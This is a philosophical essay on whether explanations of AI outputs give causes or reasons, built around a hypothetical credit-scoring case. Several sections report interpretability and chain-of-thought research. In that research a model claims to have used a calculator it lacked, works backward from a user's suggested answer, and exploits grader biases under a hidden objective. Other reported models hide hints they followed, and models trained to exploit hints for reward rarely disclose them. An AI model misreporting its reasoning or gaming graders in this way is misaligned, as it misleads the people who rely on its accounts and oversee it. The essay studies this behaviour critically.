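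Keith Lehrer's 1971 example is a greater threat, because he used it to argue that a belief can rest on evidence that doesn't cause it. A lawyer who trusts tarot cards concludes from a reading that his client didn't commit a particular murder. He then reviews the evidence and finds a complicated but valid argument for the same conclusion. But the crime is so horrible that the argument alone would never have persuaded him, and only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer held that the lawyer nevertheless knows his client is innocent, thanks to the argument. Many epistemologists disagree. But even if Lehrer is right, the lawyer would mislead the court if he said that the argument had convinced him, and Lucie's question is about what produced her score.

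### Explaining actions without causes

Other philosophers deny that explanations by reasons are causal. In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru credits Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon with meeting Davidson's challenge. Wilson and Sehon explain actions by their goals. On a view like theirs, the landlord acted over the rent if he was directing the eviction at getting his money, and we needn't add that a mental state caused it. We can try to work out his goal by asking what he would have done in other circumstances, for example if the tenant had owed as much but never complained about the damp.

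*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* attacks Davidson's argument more directly. Davidson wanted to explain why someone acts on one reason rather than another. To do that, he needs the idea that some reasons motivate more strongly than others, as well as the claim that reasons cause actions. His opponents can use the idea of motivational strength too, so the need to explain why one reason prevailed doesn't favour either side until one of them gives a better account of motivational strength.

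Capraru agrees that Davidson's argument fails but defends its conclusion on other grounds. People often do what they have reason to do, and this would be a huge coincidence if their reasons didn't help to cause their actions. That seems right to me as a general argument, but it doesn't help with individual cases.

The landlord's reasons might cause most of what he does without having caused this eviction.

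The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal view as dominant, but the constraint claim would hold even if that view were wrong. An operative consideration is by definition whatever produced an output, so a claim about one is causal even if claims about people's reasons are not. Whether it is ever the network's motivating reason is a separate question. Someone who explains actions by their goals also needs to know what the agent would have done if things had been different, and interventions show this for a network.

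### Block's lookup table

We can also change Lucie's application and run the network again to see what would have happened, without looking inside it. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary machine that suggests what such tests might miss. Its programmers have stored in it every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. Whenever someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything so far and prints its next line. It would pass for an intelligent person, yet Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. Nobody could build it, because there are far more such conversations than particles in the universe. But if the machine is conceivable, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour.

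Imagine a table that happens to list the same score as SmartCredit for every possible application. It gives Lucie a 550, and it would have given her a higher score if she had paid on time, because her application would have matched a different row. Suppose that SmartCredit computes its scores by first estimating each applicant's ethnicity, while the table doesn't estimate anything. The claim "An estimate of her ethnicity lowered her score" is then true of SmartCredit but false of the table, although no test that looks only at inputs and outputs could tell them apart.

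The difference between the two systems may not matter to Lucie if she only wants to know which facts in her application affected the decision. The systems treat every possible applicant identically, so she could learn this from a complete record of inputs and outputs. But nobody has a complete record. Testers try a limited number of cases, and two systems that give the same outputs on all of them may differ on the next one.

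In an example from Millière and Buckner, Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3, an early language model, did about as well as nine-year-old children on standard stories that test whether someone understands that other people can have false beliefs. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories, and the model's performance dropped sharply. Psychologists can infer a good deal from a child's correct answers because they already know something about how children arrive at them, but a model might have got the same answers from patterns in its training data.

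### How a model adds 36 and 59

Block's machine is easy to build for sums of two numbers below 100, since its table needs only 10,000 entries. A child who adds the ones, carries and adds the tens will give the same answers by a different method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a third method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

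The researchers first trained a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude, with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the answer, and removed the parts that contributed little. Because the graph describes the stand-in, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself.

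For 36 + 59, the graph had two parallel routes. One combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get an approximate sum near 92. The other used only the last digits, and worked like a memorised table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as the first graph.

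Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Its explanations imitate the ones people wrote in its training data, but its method of adding is whatever training happened to produce.

The model's reply justifies its answer, since anyone who follows the steps can see that 95 is right, but it doesn't seem to describe how the model got there. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction between why a behaviour occurred and why it is correct. The paper also proposes that an explanation succeeds if what the listener comes to believe about the system doesn't conflict with anything she later sees it do. By that standard, the explanation about carrying could succeed for as long as the model kept adding correctly. Someone may have to look inside the model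 to find an observation that conflicts with that explanation.

The case against carrying rests mainly on the graph, in which the approximate route doesn't depend on the result of adding the ones. The researchers also tested the 6-and-9 feature on a reference to volume 36 of a journal, where it helped the model predict the year, 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. This confirms that the feature helps determine the last digit, but it doesn't distinguish the two methods, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both leave a 1 to carry. To distinguish them, the researchers could replace the 6-and-9 feature with the feature for 2 and 3 while the model adds 36 + 59. The sum would still end in 5, but there would be nothing to carry, so the model should answer 85 if it carries and 95 if it relies on "near 92".

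### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also compared three problems in which Claude wrote out its reasoning. In the first, it had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it used the square root of 64. In the second, it had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate without a tool. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but we can reject that claim without looking at the graph, because it had no access to one. The graph also contained no sign of a real calculation, though the researchers add that their method might have missed one.

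In the third problem, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. (The cosine is actually about 0.755, if the angle is in radians.) The graph shows that the model worked backward from the user's answer. It divided 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by, and presented the result as the cosine.

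When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the answer moved away from 0.8. They also changed the number the user suggested. In the cosine problem, the written reasoning always ended at the new number, while in the square root problem the model got 8 whatever the user suggested. Changing the suggestion didn't require looking inside the model, and it would have been enough to show that the model depended on the suggestion in the cosine problem. The graph also showed how the model used the suggestion, but not why it relied on it at all, because the method doesn't trace what directs the model's attention to one part of a prompt.

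An output doesn't always have a single reason. Lindsey and colleagues examined the model that Marks's team had trained to exploit the supposed biases of graders. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features for the graders' biases promoted this answer, but only weakly. Features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, promoted it more strongly, so training seems to have given the model a plain habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes. Yet when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables", so the weaker cause was still decisive. In another case, the hidden objective contributed more. The probability that the model would start an unrequested extra verse after a poem fell from about 48 to 12 per cent when the researchers suppressed the same features.

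Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. They also had a good idea of what they would find in the cosine problem before they looked. So these cases show that a model's account of its own working can be wrong and that inspection can sometimes detect the error, but we can't infer from them how often either happens.

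### How often models disclose a hint

Researchers have tried to measure how often a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer, using a simpler test that doesn't involve looking inside the network. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one of the answers. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

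Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main results. When the models followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Models that learned in further training to exploit hints for reward disclosed this less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young then ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always favoured a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and disclosed the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models didn't disclose hints noticeably more often than smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice that in the earlier study. Young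 suggests, as explanations for the increase, that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have been updated since, and that his judge counted more things as disclosure.

Comparing Young's two methods shows that the judging matters a great deal. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as disclosure, and a panel of three other models judged the rest.

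| What the hint claimed | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
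| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge considered them to have openly relied on him only about half the time. Davidson's distinction applies here again, because a model can write that a professor favours C, give some chemistry, and choose C without indicating which of the two determined its answer.

Young's figures have another weakness. He ran each question only once without a hint, so he couldn't measure how often a model would have switched to the hinted answer anyway. Each accidental switch would count as a followed hint and probably as a concealed one. He also found that hint-related words appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, and takes this to suggest that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it. But the reasoning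 is just more text the model produced, and a final answer to a multiple-choice question may leave out the hint simply because it is short.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make the more basic objection that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. An explanation can leave something out and still be faithful. In their tests of three small models, at least 80 per cent of the explanations failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. In one of several further tests, they replaced each of these explanations with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases, so the written reasoning had contributed to it. They also report that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it.

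These results show that the reasoning affects the answer, but a text can help produce an answer and still misreport where it came from. Claude's invented 0.8, for example, was a real step on the way to writing "4". Similarly, a model might write arguments for C only because of the professor's hint, and those arguments might then lead it to choose C.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked each model the same question 128 times, to see whether it would mention the hint if it had more chances. If n of the samples follow the hint and c of these mention it, the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen samples mentions it is

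faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With the professor hint, one model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. With two less obvious kinds of hint, extra samples made hardly any difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness, at least for the professor hint, is incompleteness.

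A model can score high on this measure even if most of its explanations leave out the hint. If 100 samples follow the hint and only 10 mention it, faithful@16 is 0.84. The model can evidently mention the professor, but someone who receives a single explanation has a 90 per cent chance of not hearing about him. Still, Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving something out differs from saying something false. Finding that French film also lowered Lucie's score would refute the bank if it had told her that her late payments were the only cause, but not if it had told her they were one of the causes.

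### Several mechanisms that fit the same network

All this assumes that inspection can identify what a network is doing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough for them to check thousands of possible explanations. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

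Méloux and colleagues followed two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. The first is to find a part of the network that gives the right outputs when everything else is removed, then interpret its neurons. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. To test a candidate, researchers copy those neurons' activations from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms. Both passed this test perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 ways.

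The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that worked.

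Denis Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that the second strategy has a deeper problem. If researchers may translate between activations and an algorithm's steps in any way, however complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions every network implements every algorithm. They even got perfect scores from untrained language models with random weights. Their argument resembles Newman's objection to Russell, and the natural reply is to allow only simple translations, such as weighted sums. But that is reasonable only if networks store the information they use in a simple form, as Othello-GPT seems to.

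Some of the rival explanations conflict less than they appear to. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when only one is true and 2 when both are true. The neuron computes "or" if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", but "and" if we set the threshold at 1.5. These descriptions conflict only because they reduce three activation values to two. We can avoid the conflict by saying that the neuron counts its true inputs.

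The 85 working parts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a part that could do the job alone may not be one the whole network relies on. If 85 people at a bank have the authority to approve a loan, we may still be able to find out who approved this one. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest a stricter standard that requires researchers to account for everything in the network and give causal grounds for leaving out any component. They doubt that simplicity can determine which explanation is right, since it would be odd to dismiss an explanation because it has one more neuron than a completely different rival.

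Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be the only one if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently and make the same predictions. This may satisfy an engineer, but it would satisfy Lucie less if two explanations predicted her score equally well and only one of them involved an estimate of her ethnicity. We also can't be sure that the problem goes away in large language models, which are very different from these toy networks. Méloux and colleagues reasonably think that anyone who expects it to go away should show why.

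### What inspection can rule out

These results weaken the case for calling any one circuit in a network the reason for an output. They weaken the constraint claim much less, because a finding that is incompatible with an explanation stays incompatible however many other explanations fit. A size 12 footprint can rule out a suspect who wears a size 7, even if it can't identify the burglar because hundreds of men in town wear a 12.

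Researchers can still wrongly rule out an explanation. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they disabled one layer in a language model, later layers often partly made up for it. So if researchers erase the information about late payments from one layer and the score doesn't change, that information may still have mattered in the original run, and something else may have made up for its loss. Or the late payments and the interest in French film might each have been enough to keep the score at 550. Erasing either one alone would then change nothing, and a careless researcher would conclude that neither mattered. She would have to erase both together to find out.

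An intervention can also mislead by making an unimportant state look important. Méloux and colleagues mention a dispute about this. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can activate pathways that lie dormant in normal use, changing the output for reasons that played no part in the original run. If a researcher inserts an artificial "late payment" pattern and the score falls, she has shown only that late payments could have lowered Lucie's score, not that they did.

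Suppose researchers take all these precautions and find that Lucie's score depended on French film and not on her late payments. There may still be thousands of ways to describe the computation. These descriptions might differ on which neurons carried the information about films, or on whether the model treated it as a sign of low income or of a plan to move to Paris. But the late payments don't lower Lucie's score in any of them, so the bank's explanation is false whichever description is correct.

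## Whether a network can have reasons and answer for them

Suppose researchers establish that Lucie's interest in French film lowered her score. The bank could then truthfully call it the operative consideration. That wouldn't be enough to make it the model's *reason* for marking her down, because a motivating reason is a consideration that an agent takes to favour what it does. Rain can be a driver's reason for slowing down, but it is only a cause of her car's skidding.

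Lucie could in principle take her complaint to the model if it is like the driver, but if it is like the car, somebody else has to answer for her score.

### A hiring manager who disagrees with the software

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that explainable AI should supply reasons, because without them people often can't be responsible for decisions they make with a machine's help. In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager filling a senior post, puts April, a Black woman, among his top three candidates, but the company's software leaves her out. Herbert has good but not conclusive reasons for choosing her, since she has relevant experience, excellent grades from Yale and a foreign language. He knows that a trustworthy organisation has certified the software, but also that certified software can be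 biased.

The software may have marked April down because of her race and sex. Or it may have detected that people with exactly her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, in which case the strengths that make Herbert want to hire her are, taken together, a reason not to. Without an explanation, he can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he follows the software or overrules it. Baum and colleagues conclude that he isn't directly responsible for that choice, because responsibility requires being in a position to know what one is doing. They concede that a track record would sometimes help. But a track record is hard to establish for hiring, since the company never finds out how the people it rejected would have done.

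To settle the disagreement, Herbert has to know which facts the software relied on and what it counted them for. Suppose April got into Yale only after her mother bribed the school. The software gives her no credit for Yale because of the bribe, and also treats the bribe as a sign of bad character. Herbert, who has few scruples himself, thinks it shows that she comes from a rich, well-connected family and would be an asset. If he learns only that the software would have recommended her had there been no bribe, he can't tell which role the bribe played. Imagine that the software gives these scores to candidates who are otherwise alike:

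| Went to Yale | Mother paid a bribe | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 50 |
| yes | no | 70 |
| no | yes | 40 |
| yes | yes | 40 |

April gets 40 points and would have got 70 without the bribe. Ten of the missing points are a penalty for the bribe, since it also takes ten points from a candidate who didn't go to Yale. The other twenty are the credit for going to Yale, which the bribe cancels. Herbert might agree with cancelling the credit but object to the penalty.

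Baum and colleagues say that the software has motivating reasons in a "functional" sense, which doesn't require it to be aware of anything. In this sense, a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining the output. They count a system as reasoning if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions when it has certain information. This account makes a motivating reason much the same as an operative consideration, and it also seems to imply that a smoke alarm goes off for a reason.

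They admit that a network may have no decision process of the relevant kind, or one that nobody can access, or reasons too complicated for people to understand. They suggest building a simpler system that makes much the same recommendations for similar candidates and to which we can properly attribute reasons. But they also want a reason explanation to cite the information that actually contributed to the recommendation, and the simpler system may make the same recommendations using different information.

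In the talk *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, Logins (2025) set out to consider whether explainable AI would improve if it shifted its focus from causal explanation to explanation by reasons.

### Graff's dilemma

Graff (2025) argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that Baum and colleagues and Zerilli are both mistaken. He divides theories of reason explanations into two families. The first, which includes Davidson's, explains acting for a reason by what causes or disposes someone to act. The second, the interpretative family, holds that a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Graff thinks that neither kind of theory lets us attribute reasons to black-box models.

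He objects that, on the first kind of theory, it is unclear how a black-box model's causal or dispositional states could ground the normative attitudes that motivating reasons involve. To have a normative attitude, in this sense, is to take something to count for or against something else. A man who sneezes because of pollen doesn't take the pollen to count in favour of sneezing.

It is also unclear how brain states ground such attitudes, and nobody infers that people lack them. But we have other evidence that people have them. A human credit assessor who holds late payments against applicants does more than lower their scores. She gives the late payments less weight if ten punctual years followed, ignores them if she learns that they were a clerical error, and complains if a colleague lends to someone with a worse record. SmartCredit may also give late payments less weight after ten punctual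 years, if it learned to from the assessors' scores. But it has no input through which it could learn of a clerical error, and it can't complain. So there is little reason to think that it *takes* anything to count against Lucie, and Graff's objection looks sound for a classifier of this kind.

A language model can do all three, at least in words. *Against Coercion* (2026) claims that current language models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons. It uses a weak standard from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent meets the standard if it has a mechanism that would, in at least one other possible situation, recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it, even if the agent doesn't act on the best reasons. Whether a model meets this standard depends on what "recognise" means. If it means "react to", even a smoke alarm meets it. If it means "take as a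 reason", we have to answer Graff's question of whether a model has normative attitudes before we can apply the standard.

*Against Coercion* also asks why a system that can respond to its users' reasons couldn't respond to its own. Perhaps it could, but following someone's reasons is not the same as having any. A historian, for example, can work out why Napoleon invaded Russia without having a reason to invade it.

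Designers can also write reasons into a system. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes an architecture that represents normative reasons explicitly, using a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty. In Horty's logic, a reason is the premise of a *default*, a rule that holds unless something overrides it. One default might be "if the applicant has paid late, refuse the loan", and a second, with higher priority, might override it if the payments were recorded in error. An engineer could point to the place in such a system where late payment counts against lending. She could do the same with the bank's lending manual, though the people who wrote the manual, rather than the manual itself, hold late payment against Lucie.

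In his dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff develops a version of Horty's logic that assigns numbers to propositions and defaults, so that several weak reasons can add up. He also sketches how a program could learn these numbers by the method used to train neural networks. He thinks such systems might respond well to morally relevant facts in limited domains. But he argues that no existing or foreseeable AI system has moral reasons, because AI systems don't share our "form of life", Wittgenstein's term for the shared activities that give our words their sense. If he would say the same about motivating reasons, finding Horty's logic inside a trained network wouldn't convince him that the network had them.

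The interpretative theories seem more promising for machines, because taking the intentional stance towards a chess computer already presents its moves as reasonable. We can say that it moved its knight to protect the queen, because losing her would probably lose the game. Graff requires that whoever gives a reason explanation can accurately answer normative why-questions, such as why the queen was worth protecting, and that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs we can recognise.

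It is much harder to attribute reasons to SmartCredit than to the chess computer. If it only wants to assign risk scores, as Zerilli said of the parole network, then that desire gives it no reason to choose 550 over 700. We could say instead that it wants to assign *accurate* scores and believes that people who follow French film are bad at repaying loans. But if Lucie asks why it believes this, we can only describe how it was trained. A human lender with the same prejudice would offer some justification, such as that film lovers are idle. Graff seems right about SmartCredit here too, though it differs from the chess computer only in degree.

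Some systems fit the interpretative theories better. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that we have good reasons to view some AI systems as intentional agents. It cites programs that plan ahead. Their goals correspond to desires, their intermediate states to intentions and their model of the environment to beliefs. But designers give these programs explicit goals, which an interpreter can look up, whereas Graff is writing about black-box models. The paper also argues that our wish for explainable systems is a reason to prefer those we can see as choosing between alternatives. That may be a good reason to build such systems, but it doesn't make SmartCredit one of them.

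Language models will keep answering why-questions as long as someone asks them. A model that marked Lucie down for French film could say that film lovers tend to have irregular incomes, that people with irregular incomes miss payments, and so on. But Graff requires the answers to be accurate, and their fluency is no evidence that they are. Claude's account of how it adds was apparently false, and models often fail to mention a hint they have followed. *Follow the Norm* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in moral decisions. The researchers fine-tuned models on data about social norms, and in all three models they tested, the chosen action diverged systematically from the stated rationale. Training on examples of norm-breaking led models to justify harmful actions by self-interest. Some also justified withholding information with language from safety training, such as "setting boundaries".

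People's explanations of themselves are often false as well, so Graff can't demand perfect accuracy without implying that people have no reasons either. But people have fairly stable concerns. Suppose the bank runs the same language model twice on Lucie's application, first with instructions to be a cautious lender and then a generous one. Its output is a fluent argument for refusing her the first time and for lending to her the second. A barrister also argues for whichever side hires her, but her friends can find out what she really thinks. Researchers could check whether the model has a view of its own by looking inside it for an assessment of Lucie that stays the same under both sets of instructions. If they found none, it would be hard to say whose perspective the explanation was supposed to capture.

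Graff concludes that causal explanations suit XAI better, and warns that talk of a model's reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely on the model too much. Herbert can accept this without losing much, because the table of scores gives him the causal finding he needed to settle the disagreement. The bribe lowers the score by ten points and cancels the credit for Yale, whether or not the software has a motivating reason to penalize bribery. Baum and colleagues therefore make a good case for telling people which considerations affected the result and how they combined, but the software doesn't need to have motivating reasons for that case to hold.

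If a colleague had rejected April because of the bribe, though, Herbert could have asked her to defend that, and she would have owed him an answer.

### Commitments and entitlements

Robert Brandom builds his account of language on this kind of obligation. As Sparrow and Flenady (2025) explain in *The Testimony Gap*, he holds that asserting something is an act for which the speaker is responsible. She undertakes a *commitment* to her claim and must show, if asked, that she has an *entitlement* to it. Her listeners may then use the claim in their own reasoning and refer anyone who challenges it back to her.

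The meaning of a claim depends on what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who says that a coin is pure copper is committed to saying that it conducts electricity, and can't also say that it is pure aluminium. Some claims also have consequences for what to do. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire, but has no thought of grabbing a favourite toy and running. The child has said the words without understanding what they mean.

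All the participants keep score of what they and the others are committed and entitled to, so a place in the space of reasons is a social status. A woman may consider herself a good chess player, but her standing as one depends on players whose judgement she respects.

A short conversation shows how the scoring works. Lucie rings the bank, and a clerk called Dan tells her that she is a high risk. When she asks why, he says that she has paid late three times. Lucie sends him a letter in which her old bank admits that it recorded those payments wrongly, and Dan accepts that the letter is genuine and correct.

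| Step | What Dan is committed to | What he is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| He says Lucie is a high risk | she is a high risk | this claim, unless someone challenges it |
| She asks why | the same claim | nothing until he supports it |
| He cites three late payments | she is a high risk; she paid late | both claims, if late payment is good evidence of risk |
| He accepts the letter | both claims, and that the records were wrong | only that the records were wrong |

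In the last row, Dan is committed to more than he is entitled to. He has to take back his claim about the late payments, and either take back "high risk" or find other support for it. A colleague who wrote "high risk" in Lucie's file because Dan said so has also lost her entitlement to it. A manager who thinks the letter is a forgery will keep a different score, and the manager and Dan will have to argue about it.

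SmartCredit can produce only something resembling Dan's opening claim, while a language model could produce everything Dan said, including the retraction. Philosophers disagree about whether producing those words would amount to doing what Dan did.

### Tools, players and simulations

Bert Heinrichs and Sebastian Knell argued in 2021 that AI systems don't belong in the space of reasons, at least for now. They discussed recommendation systems, a program that plays Go and a network that classifies skin lesions, all of which produce outputs that people treat as knowledge. A reader who is asked how she knows she will like a novel may reply that Amazon recommended it. But she can't discuss the novel with Amazon, as she could with a bookseller. Heinrichs and Knell consider these systems very sophisticated tools. They think the systems can't undertake commitments, because the systems seem unable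 to understand themselves as standing in normative relations to anyone.

The comparison with the bookseller has dated quickly, since readers can now discuss novels with a chatbot. Heinrichs and Knell, though, distinguish holding a conversation from exchanging reasons. They even doubt Brandom's own view that the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, is quite a suitable test here. But they concede that nobody knows exactly which capacities a system needs, and that future systems may have them. This makes it hard to say what a chatbot that converses as well as Dan still lacks.

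Marchettoni (2025) takes the opposite view in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, arguing that neural networks can be rational agents however complex they are. On his view, any system that can play Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons has a place in the space of reasons. He is surely right about complexity, since brains are complex too, but Heinrichs and Knell exclude neural networks because they think such systems can't undertake commitments. They mention complexity to explain why people mistake these systems for more than tools, and why a doctor can't check a system's diagnosis as she could check a thermometer. So the disagreement is about whether playing the game well is enough to undertake commitments.

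*Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms*, an older paper by Marchettoni (2014), suggests why it might be. Marchettoni argued that Brandom fails to distinguish norms from mere regularities in behaviour, and suggested that we can translate talk of normative attitudes into talk of dispositions. He intended this as a criticism. But if he is right, Dan's commitment consists of his disposition to defend his claim or take it back, and other people's disposition to hold him to it. A machine would then have undertaken a commitment too if it had the same dispositions and the people around it treated it the same way.

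"LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" argues that no current language model has entered the space of reasons, and Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends and extends the argument. It relies on Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely acting in accordance with it. A parked car, for example, stays within the speed limit without obeying it. Children learn to talk among people who correct them and hold them answerable for what they say, whereas a language model learns which words tend to follow which. The article holds that fine-tuning with human feedback only improves these statistics. Sambrotta concludes that chatbots simulate assertion, and he calls their outputs "degenerate speech acts" because they have the form of assertions but nobody undertakes the commitment that an assertion involves.

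The contrast between norms and statistics is weaker than it looks. A neuroscientist describing how a child learns to talk would mention changing connections between neurons, but not norms. If the child can still be learning norms, then describing a model's training in terms of probabilities doesn't show that the model hasn't learned any.

Sambrotta's better argument is that people don't treat a model as answerable for what it says, but this threatens to become circular. If models are outside the game because nobody holds them to their claims, and nobody holds them to their claims because they are outside the game, then we could let them in by treating them differently. Brandom has a partial answer because he requires recognition to be mutual, so a player must keep score on others as well as have them keep score on her. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that this mutuality is missing,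 since people assess what AI systems produce while the systems keep no score themselves. Yet chatbots point out when users contradict themselves, and someone who calls this mere imitation needs to say what real scorekeeping would add.

Sambrotta also rejects the idea that chatbots assert things on someone else's behalf, because there is usually no identifiable person or organisation behind what they say. Lucie is dealing with an identifiable organisation, a bank, though Sambrotta's point may hold for a student chatting with a general-purpose model. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereavement travel. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

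### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't assert anything, because asserting something means taking responsibility for it and machines can't be responsible for anything. On their view, a machine's outputs are therefore not testimony, and nobody can take its word for something as they might take Dan's. They call this the "testimony gap".

Sparrow and Flenady illustrate this with Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. But the parrot hasn't described anything, so we can reason only from the fact that it made that noise. When a person says "That is red", we can also reason from what they said. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawk and have no conceptual content. They disagree with Cappelen and Dever, who think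 SmartCredit's output is about Lucie.

They sometimes overstate their conclusion, as when they say that a machine's "assertions" by themselves give us no reason to believe anything. If a parrot reliably squawks at red things, its squawk is a good reason to believe that something red is nearby, as Brandom himself allows. Their argument supports the narrower conclusion that a machine's "assertions" don't give us the kind of reason we get from someone's word.

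They deny that machines can be responsible because, they argue, we must be able to imagine a responsible being feeling remorse and suffering punishment. We recognise such feelings in people's faces and bodies, and a machine that looks like a filing cabinet shows no such signs. They know that this is controversial, and say that any other ground for denying responsibility would serve their argument as well. But someone may be able to answer for a claim without being open to blame for wrongdoing. A four-year-old is too young to blame for much, yet she can tell her father that the dog is in the garden and, if he asks how she knows, say that she saw it through the window. If machines are exempt from blame only because they can't suffer, it doesn't obviously follow that they can't answer "How do you know?"

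Sparrow and Flenady wrote that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured but couldn't stop at a red light, and they took this as evidence against its having the concept *red*. This example has also lost some force, because companies increasingly deploy language models as agents, which act on what they write. Sparrow and Flenady can still say that nobody could hold such an agent responsible if it failed to stop.

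Sparrow and Flenady think people can rely on a machine if a suitable person vouches for it. By vouching for its output, she brings it into the space of reasons as a commitment of her own. If someone challenges her and she only points to the machine's output, she has at best excused herself. To justify her claim, she has to give reasons for trusting the machine. They don't always require her to explain how it works. It may be enough that someone whose peers respect her judgement has observed it to be reliable over time.

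The evidence the bank's credit manager needs depends on what she claims. Suppose she has checked SmartCredit's scores against ten years of repayments and found that people with low scores default far more often. She can then say that applicants who score 550 are a worse risk than those who score 750, but not that Lucie's late payments produced her 550, because the repayment records would look the same if French film had produced it. To support that explanation, she needs evidence about what happened inside SmartCredit when it scored Lucie.

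People can also judge whether a machine is entitled to a sentence without deciding whether it asserted anything. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's notion of entitlement in proposing to measure how far the confidence of a language model's text exceeds the support for it. If a model writes that a treatment definitely works when the evidence is weak, readers may treat the claim as settled and rely on it, even though nobody will hold the model accountable. An editor can likewise judge a leaflet overconfident without knowing who wrote it.

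### Testing for the capacities of a player

If a place in the space of reasons is a social status, inspecting a network's circuits can't reveal whether the network has that status, just as examining a woman's eyes can't reveal whether she has a driving licence. Cappelen and Dever would then be right that the internalist approach is never enough by itself, though for a different reason from theirs. But inspection might show whether a network has the capacities needed to give and ask for reasons, just as an eye test can show that someone sees too badly to drive.

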